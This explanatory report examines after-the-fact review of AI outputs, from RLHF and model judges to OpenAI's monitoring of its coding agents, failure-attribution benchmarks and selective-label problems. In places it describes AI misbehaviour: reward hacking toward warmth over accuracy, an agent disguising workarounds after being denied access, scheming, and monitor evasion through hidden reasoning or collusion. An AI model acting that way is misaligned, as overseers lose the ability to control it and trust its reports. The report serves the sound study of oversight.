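# Retrospective Review of AI Outputs: Does Judging Decisions Afterwards Improve Oversight?

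## What is retrospective review of AI outputs, and how does it become a feedback loop?

Retrospective review of AI outputs means judging what an AI system has already written or done. The reviewer may be a person or another AI model, and may or may not know how things turned out. The review becomes part of a feedback loop when somebody uses the verdict to change the system or the rules it runs under, and reviewers then judge the changed system's outputs. Developers of language models use such loops when they train models on people's ratings of past answers, read the logs of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases), or withdraw releases that go wrong in use.

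A prospective check is any test, approval or filter applied before a system delivers an output, takes an action or is released. A third kind of check runs during the action, with a monitor that follows an agent step by step and can stop it partway through.

Tests before release miss some problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that most such tests take place in controlled settings, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Monitoring systems in real use catches some of the problems that tests miss, and the findings can improve both the system's design and the next round of tests. Whether they do depends on what reviewers can see, how well they judge it, and whether anyone acts on their conclusions.

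### A refund refused

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent handle disputed charges. A customer asks for a refund of a subscription fee, saying the subscription had already ended. The agent cites the bank's policy and politely refuses. The customer thanks it and leaves. Weeks later, the merchant confirms the cancellation, which shows that the refusal was wrong.

Whether this was a bad decision depends on what information was available to the agent, which the story leaves out. If the customer had attached the cancellation email and the agent never opened it, the agent decided badly. But if there was no email, and the merchant's records listed the subscription as active until the merchant found a fault in its billing system three weeks later, the agent may have made the best choice it could and been unlucky.

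Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information available when the agent made it. The outcome is what happened afterwards, which depends on both the decision and chance. In probability terms, decision quality is an expected value and the outcome is a single draw. If the evidence in a refund request leaves a 5% chance that the customer is right, and a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong refund, then refusing is the better choice, even though about 50 of every 1,000 such refusals will be wrong.

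The outcomes still provide evidence about the decisions. Fifty wrong refusals in a thousand fit the 5% estimate, while two hundred would suggest that the estimate is wrong or the agent is deciding badly. Bad decisions can also turn out well by luck. An agent that refused every request without reading it would often be right, and nobody would complain about those cases. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, argues for auditing good outcomes as closely as bad ones, because a good result from an unreliable process encourages people to repeat the process.

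### When the check happens, and what the reviewer knows

The bank had three chances to catch the unopened email. Before release, it could have tested the agent on a few hundred old disputes or required an employee to approve every refusal. During the conversation, a monitor could have detected that the agent was drafting a refusal without having read an attachment, and blocked the message. A reviewer who examines the case afterwards can't prevent the refusal, though the bank can still pay the customer late. But the reviewer has the complete record and possibly the merchant's confirmation, neither of which would have been available to an earlier check.

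Banks already know this division from their statistical models. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators, validation generally comes before a model's first use, and "outcomes analysis" compares the model's outputs with what happened. The guidance would not cover the refund agent, however, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. They expect a bank's general risk management to cover such systems.

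How much a reviewer can conclude depends on the material available. At minimum, the reviewer has the transcript, which records what the model saw, wrote and did, including its tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, its written reasoning. In the refund case, the transcript shows whether the agent opened the attachment, which is most of what a reviewer needs to judge the quality of the decision. It doesn't include what the merchant later discovered.

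Adding the customer's reaction helps less than one might expect. Reactions include explicit ratings and behaviour, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the examples of asking for a fresh answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. The bank's customer did none of these, and thanked the agent because the explanation sounded right. The customer had no means of checking it.

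Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this happens. The value of advice often depends on its consequences, so someone rating it at the end of a conversation has to predict them, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. A rating based on such a prediction is foresight feedback. Hindsight feedback is a rating that the evaluator gives after seeing what followed, or a simulation of it. Liang and colleagues define both in terms of the person's expected utility, but average it over different beliefs about the world. Foresight feedback uses the person's own beliefs after the conversation, while hindsight feedback uses those of a separate model of the world, which the designers can keep independent of what the AI told the person.

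Last, a reviewer may have both the transcript and the outcome. Using both to score the refusal is outcome-informed grading. This catches the error that the thank-you concealed, but knowing the result also distorts judgement. People see the event as more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and blame the decision more than the result warrants (outcome bias).

### The five stages of the loop

A working loop has to record what happened, select cases, judge them, find the cause of any failure, and change something.

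**Record.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs from an agent's log: the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions and replies, timestamps, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. The paper cautions that the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Logs may also be deleted before anyone reviews them. The paper reports that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. If the bank deletes its logs after 30 days and the merchant admits fault in the sixth week, the bank will learn that the refusal was wrong but will be unable to find out why.

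**Select.** A busy bank cannot have people read every conversation, so it picks a random sample, the cases customers complain about, or the ones an automatic filter flags. OpenAI uses such a filter on its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model examines the agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. A model reviewer like this one grades or flags the work of other models. Researchers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge".

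The methods that take less effort would miss the refund. Nobody complained about it, and a survey would hardly have helped. A participant in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' study warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Reviewing only known failures is also inadequate, because a reviewer who reads the 50 wrong refusals and none of the 950 right ones cannot tell a careless agent from a careful one that had ordinary bad luck.

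Next, a reviewer **judges** the case against a standard, which may be the bank's policy or the correct answer. Rao and colleagues note that correct answers in live systems often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive at all. The typical error at this step is a false accept, where the reviewer mistakes a failed attempt for a success. This can easily happen when a customer responds to a polite refusal with thanks. If the bank skips judging and reacts to the number of complaints instead, it will fix whatever makes people complain, which may not be what makes refusals wrong.

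To find the cause of an error, reviewers can use the three groups described by Ezell and colleagues. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as a standing instruction to treat the merchant's records as final. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a lookup tool that hit its usage limit and returned an empty case file. Cognitive errors are flaws visible in the agent's behaviour, though the term doesn't assume a human-like mind. For example, the agent may have overlooked the email it was given, or read it and misunderstood the date.

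One wrong refusal can have causes in all three groups, and each kind of cause needs a different repair. If a bank retrains its agent to be more generous when the cause was a failing lookup tool, the agent's behavior changes but the tool still fails. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log changes to each version of the model and the software around it, so that investigators can see whether a fault began with a recent update.

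**Change something.** Often nobody has planned this stage. One of the gaps that workshop participants described to Rao and colleagues was uncertainty about what to do when monitoring finds an anomaly. US bank regulators address this with "effective challenge", which requires the people who criticise a model to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Without that standing, their verdicts go unused and the next customer with a cancelled subscription gets the same refusal.

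After a change, the bank has to repeat the review, because a repair can fail or cause new errors. It can also use the finding to check future versions, by adding the old dispute to the tests that each one must pass before release.

### What a verdict can change

The bank can act on its verdict in four ways. The least invasive is to store a lesson, such as "open all attachments before refusing a refund", which the agent receives as text when it starts a later task. This doesn't change the model itself, and anyone can read and delete the lesson.

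Changing instructions or product rules has a wider effect. Most deployed models run under a system prompt, which is text from the developer that accompanies every conversation. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about news from after the end of the model's training data. The model was to state its cutoff date and not call such reports unverified. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the company may have been responding to confusing replies, which would make the edit a small example of the full feedback loop. Such edits take effect quickly, even when they are mistaken. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The bank could also change a rule outside the model, for example by requiring an employee to approve refusals above a certain sum.

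A verdict can also change whether a developer releases, restricts or withdraws a model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April after the model began to flatter users and endorse almost anything they wrote. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked good on the company's own measures.

The deepest change is to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The verdict is used as a training signal, so its effect spreads well beyond the case that prompted it, and nobody can undo it by deleting a line of text.

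### Training from human feedback, and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using people's judgments of a model's answers to adjust its weights. Lambert describes the basic version in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences as a score. Finally, they generate many answers with the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

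The usual reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. During the last step, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

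Developers now use several sources of reward, including human preferences, AI judges in place of people, and automatic checkers, such as tests that a program must pass. In each case, the score is a proxy for what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\* is the true value of an answer and r̃ is its score.

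Suppose the bank trains its agent on customers' thanks, scoring each thank-you as 1. A correct, courteous refusal has a true value of 1, so the gap between true value and score is zero. An equally courteous but incorrect refusal also scores 1, but its true value is −1, so the gap is −2. Opening the attachment takes the agent extra steps and doesn't raise its score, while a warmer tone brings more thanks.

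An agent that becomes warmer and less careful under this training is reward hacking, because it earns a high score through behaviour the designers did not want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, attributes the problem to omissions and artefacts in the measure, and notes that a model can neglect what the measure leaves out without any malice. Lambert writes that when training pushes too hard on a proxy, true quality usually rises with the score at first, then falls while the score keeps climbing. Similar behaviour can appear without further training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from exploiting a faulty task description in deployment. For example, a deployed agent told to "close disputes with satisfied customers" might do so at the expense of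 the correct answer.

Instead of relying on thanks, the bank might score each refusal by whether anyone overturns it within sixty days. The wrong refusal would then lose points if the merchant confirmed the cancellation in time. But an agent could also score well by talking customers out of appealing.

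## How do people and models review outputs after deployment, and how reliable are they?

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it reviews the work of the coding agents its staff use. AI developers rarely publish such accounts. These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code and documentation for its safeguards, and in some cases try to alter those safeguards.

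### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

After a session ends, a reviewer built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full transcript, including the agent's written reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and gives each case a category and a severity level. Human reviewers see only the suspicious cases, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

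The model finishes its review within 30 minutes of the session's end, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand (2026). One of the OpenAI researchers behind the system says the more severe cases also go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If the delay shrinks enough, the same check could eventually run before an action takes effect, which would make it prospective.

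The reviewer reads the agent's reasoning because actions can look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

In its first five months, the system covered tens of millions of transcripts, more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, but many were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims.

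The reviewer mostly found overeager behavior. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several workarounds, disguising some of them, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. The developer's instructions had encouraged this behavior, and after OpenAI reworded them, such incidents became rarer but did not stop.

The reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the agents whose transcripts it reads. Critics point out that if the newest model began to scheme, it might not report itself. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the company must watch for collusion and measure it, but argued that the strongest models are for now the best reviewers on balance, partly because the main misbehaviour OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. Several models, including older ones, also read each transcript. This is a good answer for the misbehaviour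 OpenAI has found, but it is partly circular for scheming, because the evidence that the agents don't scheme comes largely from the reviewers whose reliability is in question.

OpenAI's main evidence that the reviewer works is that it flagged every case employees had independently reported, and found others. This is weak evidence, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions might escape both them and the reviewer. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to think of a way to evade review, and that current agents tend to reveal such planning in their written reasoning, which they seem unable to control. OpenAI considers it a high priority to train models to obscure their reasoning so that it can test the reviewer against them. In a separate test, an agent tried to sabotage code changes and the latest reviewer performed perfectly, although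 OpenAI concedes that this test is easier than real traffic in several respects. The company cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the reviewer misses in real use.

### Reviewing private chats in bulk

Consumer chats raise a harder privacy problem, because customers use them to discuss their health, money and relationships. Anthropic's Clio system, published in December 2024, uses models to read the chats and shows people only the patterns. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. The system drops groups that are too small, and analysts see the remaining topics and how common they are.

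Analyzing many conversations together can reveal patterns that no single transcript shows. Anthropic used this method to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked acceptable on its own. In January 2026 its researchers applied privacy-preserving analysis to 1.5 million consumer conversations, looking for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. But a bank that used only this method would learn how many customers ask for refunds, and perhaps how many leave annoyed, without learning that the agent had left an email unopened in one of those conversations.

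### False alarms, and what zero findings show

Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 transcript in 100,000 contains a real problem, and the reviewer catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. In 10 million transcripts, the reviewer will flag 90 of the 100 real problems and about 10,000 harmless transcripts. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, are correct, so the people who check them will read more than a hundred transcripts for each real problem they find.

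A second reviewer helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, and 89% of the remaining flags would be real. If both reviewers misjudge the same transcripts, the gain is much smaller.

The other way to shorten the queue is to raise the threshold for an alert. If we cautiously read "tens of millions" as 20 million, OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts amount to 1 in 20,000 transcripts, or about seven a day over five months. The example's false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 20,000 alerts. OpenAI's reviewer therefore raises far fewer false alarms at this severity level, but a strict threshold may also miss more real cases.

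When a reviewer finds no instances of a problem, a developer can still put an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n reviews without a finding, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A bank that reads 300 refusals at random and finds no careless ones can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than about 1% of its refusals are careless.

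That assumes the reviewer never misses a case. If the reviewer detects only a share d of cases, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so the bank's bound is 2% if its reviewer spots half of all careless refusals. For OpenAI's 20 million transcripts, a detection rate of 90% would give a bound of about 1 in 6 million for top-severity behaviour. A detection rate of 10% would give a bound of about 1 in 670,000, which means the transcripts already reviewed could contain about 30 such cases. A top-severity case that the reviewer noticed but scored as moderate would count as a miss.

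Reading more transcripts can't make up for an unknown detection rate. The rate could also be lowest for scheming, the behaviour that matters most, because a scheming agent would have reason to hide it. Finding no cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, open misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against hidden misbehaviour.

### How accurate are model reviewers?

The 90% detection rate in these examples was an assumption, and measured accuracy varies greatly with the task. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses 441 cases from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns, each with a human label in one of three classes. A small language model had already classified the cases and matched the human label in 219. When GPT-4.1 judged them afresh, it matched the human label in 167 of those 219 and in 48 of the 222 that the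 small model had got wrong. GPT-4.1 was therefore right in 215 of the 441 cases (49%), no better than the model it was checking.

Newer models do better when they only have to choose between two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models on such pairs in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. On a varied set of user questions, the five models from 2026 agreed with the dataset's preference label in 72 to 80% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o from 2024 and 50% for guessing. When both answers were correct but one was deliberately less clear, the newer models picked the clearer one 94 to 98% of the time. Some of the rejected answers to the user questions may be as good as the preferred ones, so even a perfect reviewer might not agree with every label.

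*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong verdicts into judgment errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, and judgment biases, which come from features unrelated to quality. It lists twelve biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and attractive formatting. A more capable reviewer may make fewer errors, but a model trained on a reviewer's verdicts can learn to exploit its biases. If the bank's reviewer favors long explanations, training on its verdicts will produce long refusals.

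Newer models show little of the best-known bias in reviewing, which is favouring an answer for its position in a pair. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 in 100 verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance, for the two 2024 models they tested, but at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 models. Emotional wording still sways the newer models about as much as it swayed the older ones. The newer models also rate a good answer lower when someone adds an invented citation to it, though this may be sound judgement, since some of the citations were implausible.

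Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option and write no explanation. A 2026 language model cost a median of 37 times as much per judgement, which makes the cheaper models attractive for reading millions of transcripts, but the cheaper models were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical cheaper model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The same prompts also tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of reviewer, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompts' effects. Adding a different model as a second reviewer may therefore remove fewer mistakes than the calculation with independent reviewers suggests.

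**Anchoring on earlier scores.** Pipelines often pass one reviewer's score to the next, which can pull the later score towards the earlier one. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt gave only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower when given this extra information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

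Whether the prompt includes an earlier score may matter more than how high that score is. On one writing task, GPT-4.1's average score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the odds of each score were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The attempt number appeared with the earlier score, so the experiment can't completely separate their effects.

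In the compliance cases, GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of the first model's mistakes when it saw the wrong label, compared with 22% when it judged the cases afresh. When the researchers attached a false label to 167 cases that it had judged correctly, it switched to that label in 17. Telling it to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy in these cases, but did not help in a test with numerical scores, where asking for step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger. The safest remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the second reviewer's prompt.

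**Invented justifications.** A reviewer's written explanation may not give the real reasons for the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with pairs of summaries that had the same content in different words, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of software. Reviewers first judged each pair with the labels swapped. When they then saw the true labels, they changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases. Their explanations also shifted, sometimes towards the qualities the label suggested, even where the verdict stayed the same.

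Requiring the reviewers to write down evidence, with quotations, before scoring reduced the share of verdicts that changed to between 5 and 22%, but it also led them to call most of the pairs a tie. The five reviewers were small open models, and the study covers only summaries, so the figures may not hold for a reviewer like OpenAI's. But the method is easy to copy. For example, a bank could require its reviewer, before giving a verdict, to quote the passage of the transcript that shows whether the agent opened the attachment.

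Models also favour their own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people in tasks drawn from the group's research. This bias is a particular risk when a developer uses its newest model to review agents built on that same model. Telling a reviewer how the case turned out also distorts the review.

### Finding the step that went wrong

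A reviewer can correctly judge that an agent failed without identifying what the developer needs to fix. An agent may misread a number at the tenth of a hundred steps and show no sign of trouble until the last. Researchers call the search for the step that caused the failure "failure attribution".

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that require web searches and files. The task is to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting later steps to follow from the correction, would turn the failed run into a success. If several steps qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest. In the refund case, suppose the agent skips the attachment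 at step 2 and refuses at step 6. Correcting either step would prevent the wrong refusal, so the benchmark would label step 2 as the decisive mistake.

This is difficult for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of them. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Often several agents had made mistakes, and choosing the one that mattered was partly subjective, so a model that disagrees with the benchmark is not always wrong.

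Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly judged which half of the remaining log held the error. Reading the whole log identified the agent that made the error most often, 53.5% of the time, because the model could compare what all the agents had done. Reading step by step was the best way to find the step where the error occurred, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, and random guessing would have averaged about 12%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

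*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark introduced in the same month, requires models to find every error in a run. Annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in its 148 transcripts and sorted them into more than 20 categories. Some transcripts come from agents researching questions online and others from an agent fixing software. The strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires a model to identify both the location and the category of an error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research tasks and 5% on the software tasks.

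Length was again part of the problem, as the software transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and three of the eight models could not take in all the material. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at giving a transcript an overall mark than at locating its errors. Its marks correlated with people's at 0.82 on the software tasks and 0.46 on the research tasks, so a reviewer may recognise a poor run without being able to find what went wrong in it. A person needed 30 to 40 minutes per transcript. At that pace, one person would need at least 500 hours to read OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts.

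Later methods have improved these scores considerably. *FALAT* (2026) and *DAAF* (2026) report the results below for finding the exact step on Who&When. The logs from automatically generated systems have at most 10 steps, while those from the hand-built system have up to 130.

| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Step by step with GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 8% |
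| *FALAT* | 46% | 29% |
| *DAAF* | 48% | 26% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.7% accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault and 72.3% in identifying the agent, for both groups combined. The method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. A model then judges which correction would have saved the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method correctly picked step 16.

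Most of this gain comes from the procedure, since newer models still do badly when they simply read the whole log. GLM-5.2, the model behind Deng and colleagues' best result, found the exact step only 17.9% of the time that way. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that larger models were not consistently better.

But the elaborate method's advantage almost disappears if the developer only needs to know roughly where to look. GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the error in 68.5% of cases when it read the whole log, and in 71.7% with the elaborate method. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log did slightly better. A bank whose staff will read the surrounding steps anyway may not need the elaborate method.

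The largest reported gain on TRAIL comes from judging each model call or tool call separately. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 this way and reached a joint accuracy of 62% on the research tasks and 64% on the software tasks, compared with 15% and 1% when the same model read each transcript whole. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in evaluation tools. Their joint accuracy also counts only how many of the reported errors were real, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. Careful investigation can be expensive. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) improved on two other methods on TRAIL with GPT-5.6 Sol, at two to three times their cost.

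Most methods still struggle to find the critical step in long software tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested six models from 2026 and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the critical step or up to three steps before it. The models averaged 40 to 44% over seven sets of tasks, but only 13 to 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In two groups of software runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), five of the six methods found the exact step at most 12% of the time, while the sixth found it in about half of the runs.

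High scores can also reflect where errors tend to occur in a benchmark. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to locate errors, and the model found the exact step in 82% of cases from task collections not seen in training. When the runs came from unfamiliar agent software, it scored 49% over all cases, the same as always blaming the last step. Position is a poor guide in TRAIL, where always choosing the middle step is right 10% of the time on research tasks and 3% on software tasks. Even so, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a GPT-4o reviewer given only brief details of each step never picked the exact one. A bank that buys such a tool should test it on its own agent's failures and compare it with a simple rule such as blaming the last step.

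Developers can also combine a method's answers across many failures. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual failures, but each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. This is enough to decide which part of a system to repair first, but not to explain to a particular customer why the agent refused a refund.

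## Which outcomes can a reviewer not see?

A reviewer who reads every transcript correctly may still be unable to grade a decision, because nobody recorded the outcome that would show whether it was right or because that outcome never happened. Suppose the same bank uses an AI model to decide on small loans. If the model approves an applicant, the bank eventually learns whether the applicant repays. If the model refuses, there is no loan to repay, so the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

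In the selective labels problem, a decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") anyone gets to see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail hearings, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would skip the trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. If a new loan model would approve people whom the old one refused, the bank has no outcomes for those people, who are the cases where it most needs to compare the two models.

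The refund agent has a milder version of the problem. Some wrong refusals come to light when a merchant admits a mistake, but a customer who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to complain. A bank that learns only from complaints will therefore push its agent towards granting more refunds. The bank can find out whether refunds were correct by asking merchants about a random sample of them, whereas it can't find out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

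### When the visible cases mislead

The cases whose outcomes a reviewer can see are rarely typical of the rest. A judge may release a defendant because of something said in court that never enters the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded factors that affect both the decision and the outcome leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

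A model trained on cases with known outcomes can rank other cases backwards. Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery only by an invasive test, which they perform on few patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on patients who had the test, to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which of them would have an artery reopened or bypassed. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients from 65,854 emergency visits without such a test, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days. Some of the gap arises because the models were scored on different outcomes in the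 two groups, but a score below 0.5 means that the patients ranked as safer tended to do worse.

According to the researchers, this happens because patients with a normal ECG get the invasive test only if something else alarms the doctors, such as their symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. The bank could create the same distortion if it reopened weak-looking refund claims only when the customer found strong new evidence. Most of the weak-looking claims it reopened would then be valid, and an agent trained on those files would learn to trust claims that look weak.

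Choosing a different training target can help. When Schubert and colleagues trained models on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG, the models scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A successful medical alert can remove the evidence that it was right. If a model warns that a patient may die, and doctors treat and save the patient, the hospital's records show a patient who looked likely to die but lived, just as they would after a false alarm.

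Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate what happens when hospitals retrain models on such records. In one test they divided intensive-care admissions into ten equal periods and trained a model to predict deaths in one period. They simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time setting the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

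In the mildest version, the alerts saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Results varied a lot between periods, so the average over all rounds is a better guide. Average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and to 0.41 when the alerts saved half of the flagged patients. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also changed 1% of the model's correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them safe. Correct all-clears far outnumbered correct flags, so this change could have altered a similar number of records.

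When one model helps prevent bad outcomes, it can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated alerts for kidney injury, which often precedes death in intensive care. The records for training a second model included 1,074 deaths, 404 of which followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When the alerts prevented half of the injuries they correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Neither removing the patients whose doctors had acted on an alert nor marking them in the data fully restored performance.

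A hospital can mistake a useful model for a failing one even without retraining it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which an unchanged model appeared to get worse as its alerts prevented more harm. When the alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% below the true share.

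*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a hospital whose oversight committee found that a model for predicting readmissions after heart failure was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. The post warns that staff would learn to ignore such alerts. But the alerts were supposed to prompt earlier care. If staff were already acting on them when the hospital measured the model's accuracy, some of the patients counted as errors may have avoided readmission because of that care.

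Ansari and colleagues correct for this by adding the prevented cases back. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 20 of them come to harm, so 20% of the alerts appear correct. If all 100 received a treatment because of the alerts, and the treatment lowers the risk of harm by 30 percentage points, it prevented 30 cases, so 50 of the alerts were correct. The correction depends on knowing the treatment's effect, which a hospital would usually estimate by comparing treated and untreated patients. The hospital cannot test whether it has accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups.

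Evidence from live systems is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. All four declined, and the AUROC of a sepsis model fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Staff were using the predictions, so prevented cases could explain part of the decline, but it also coincided with missing and late input data, which would be a real fault and need a different repair.

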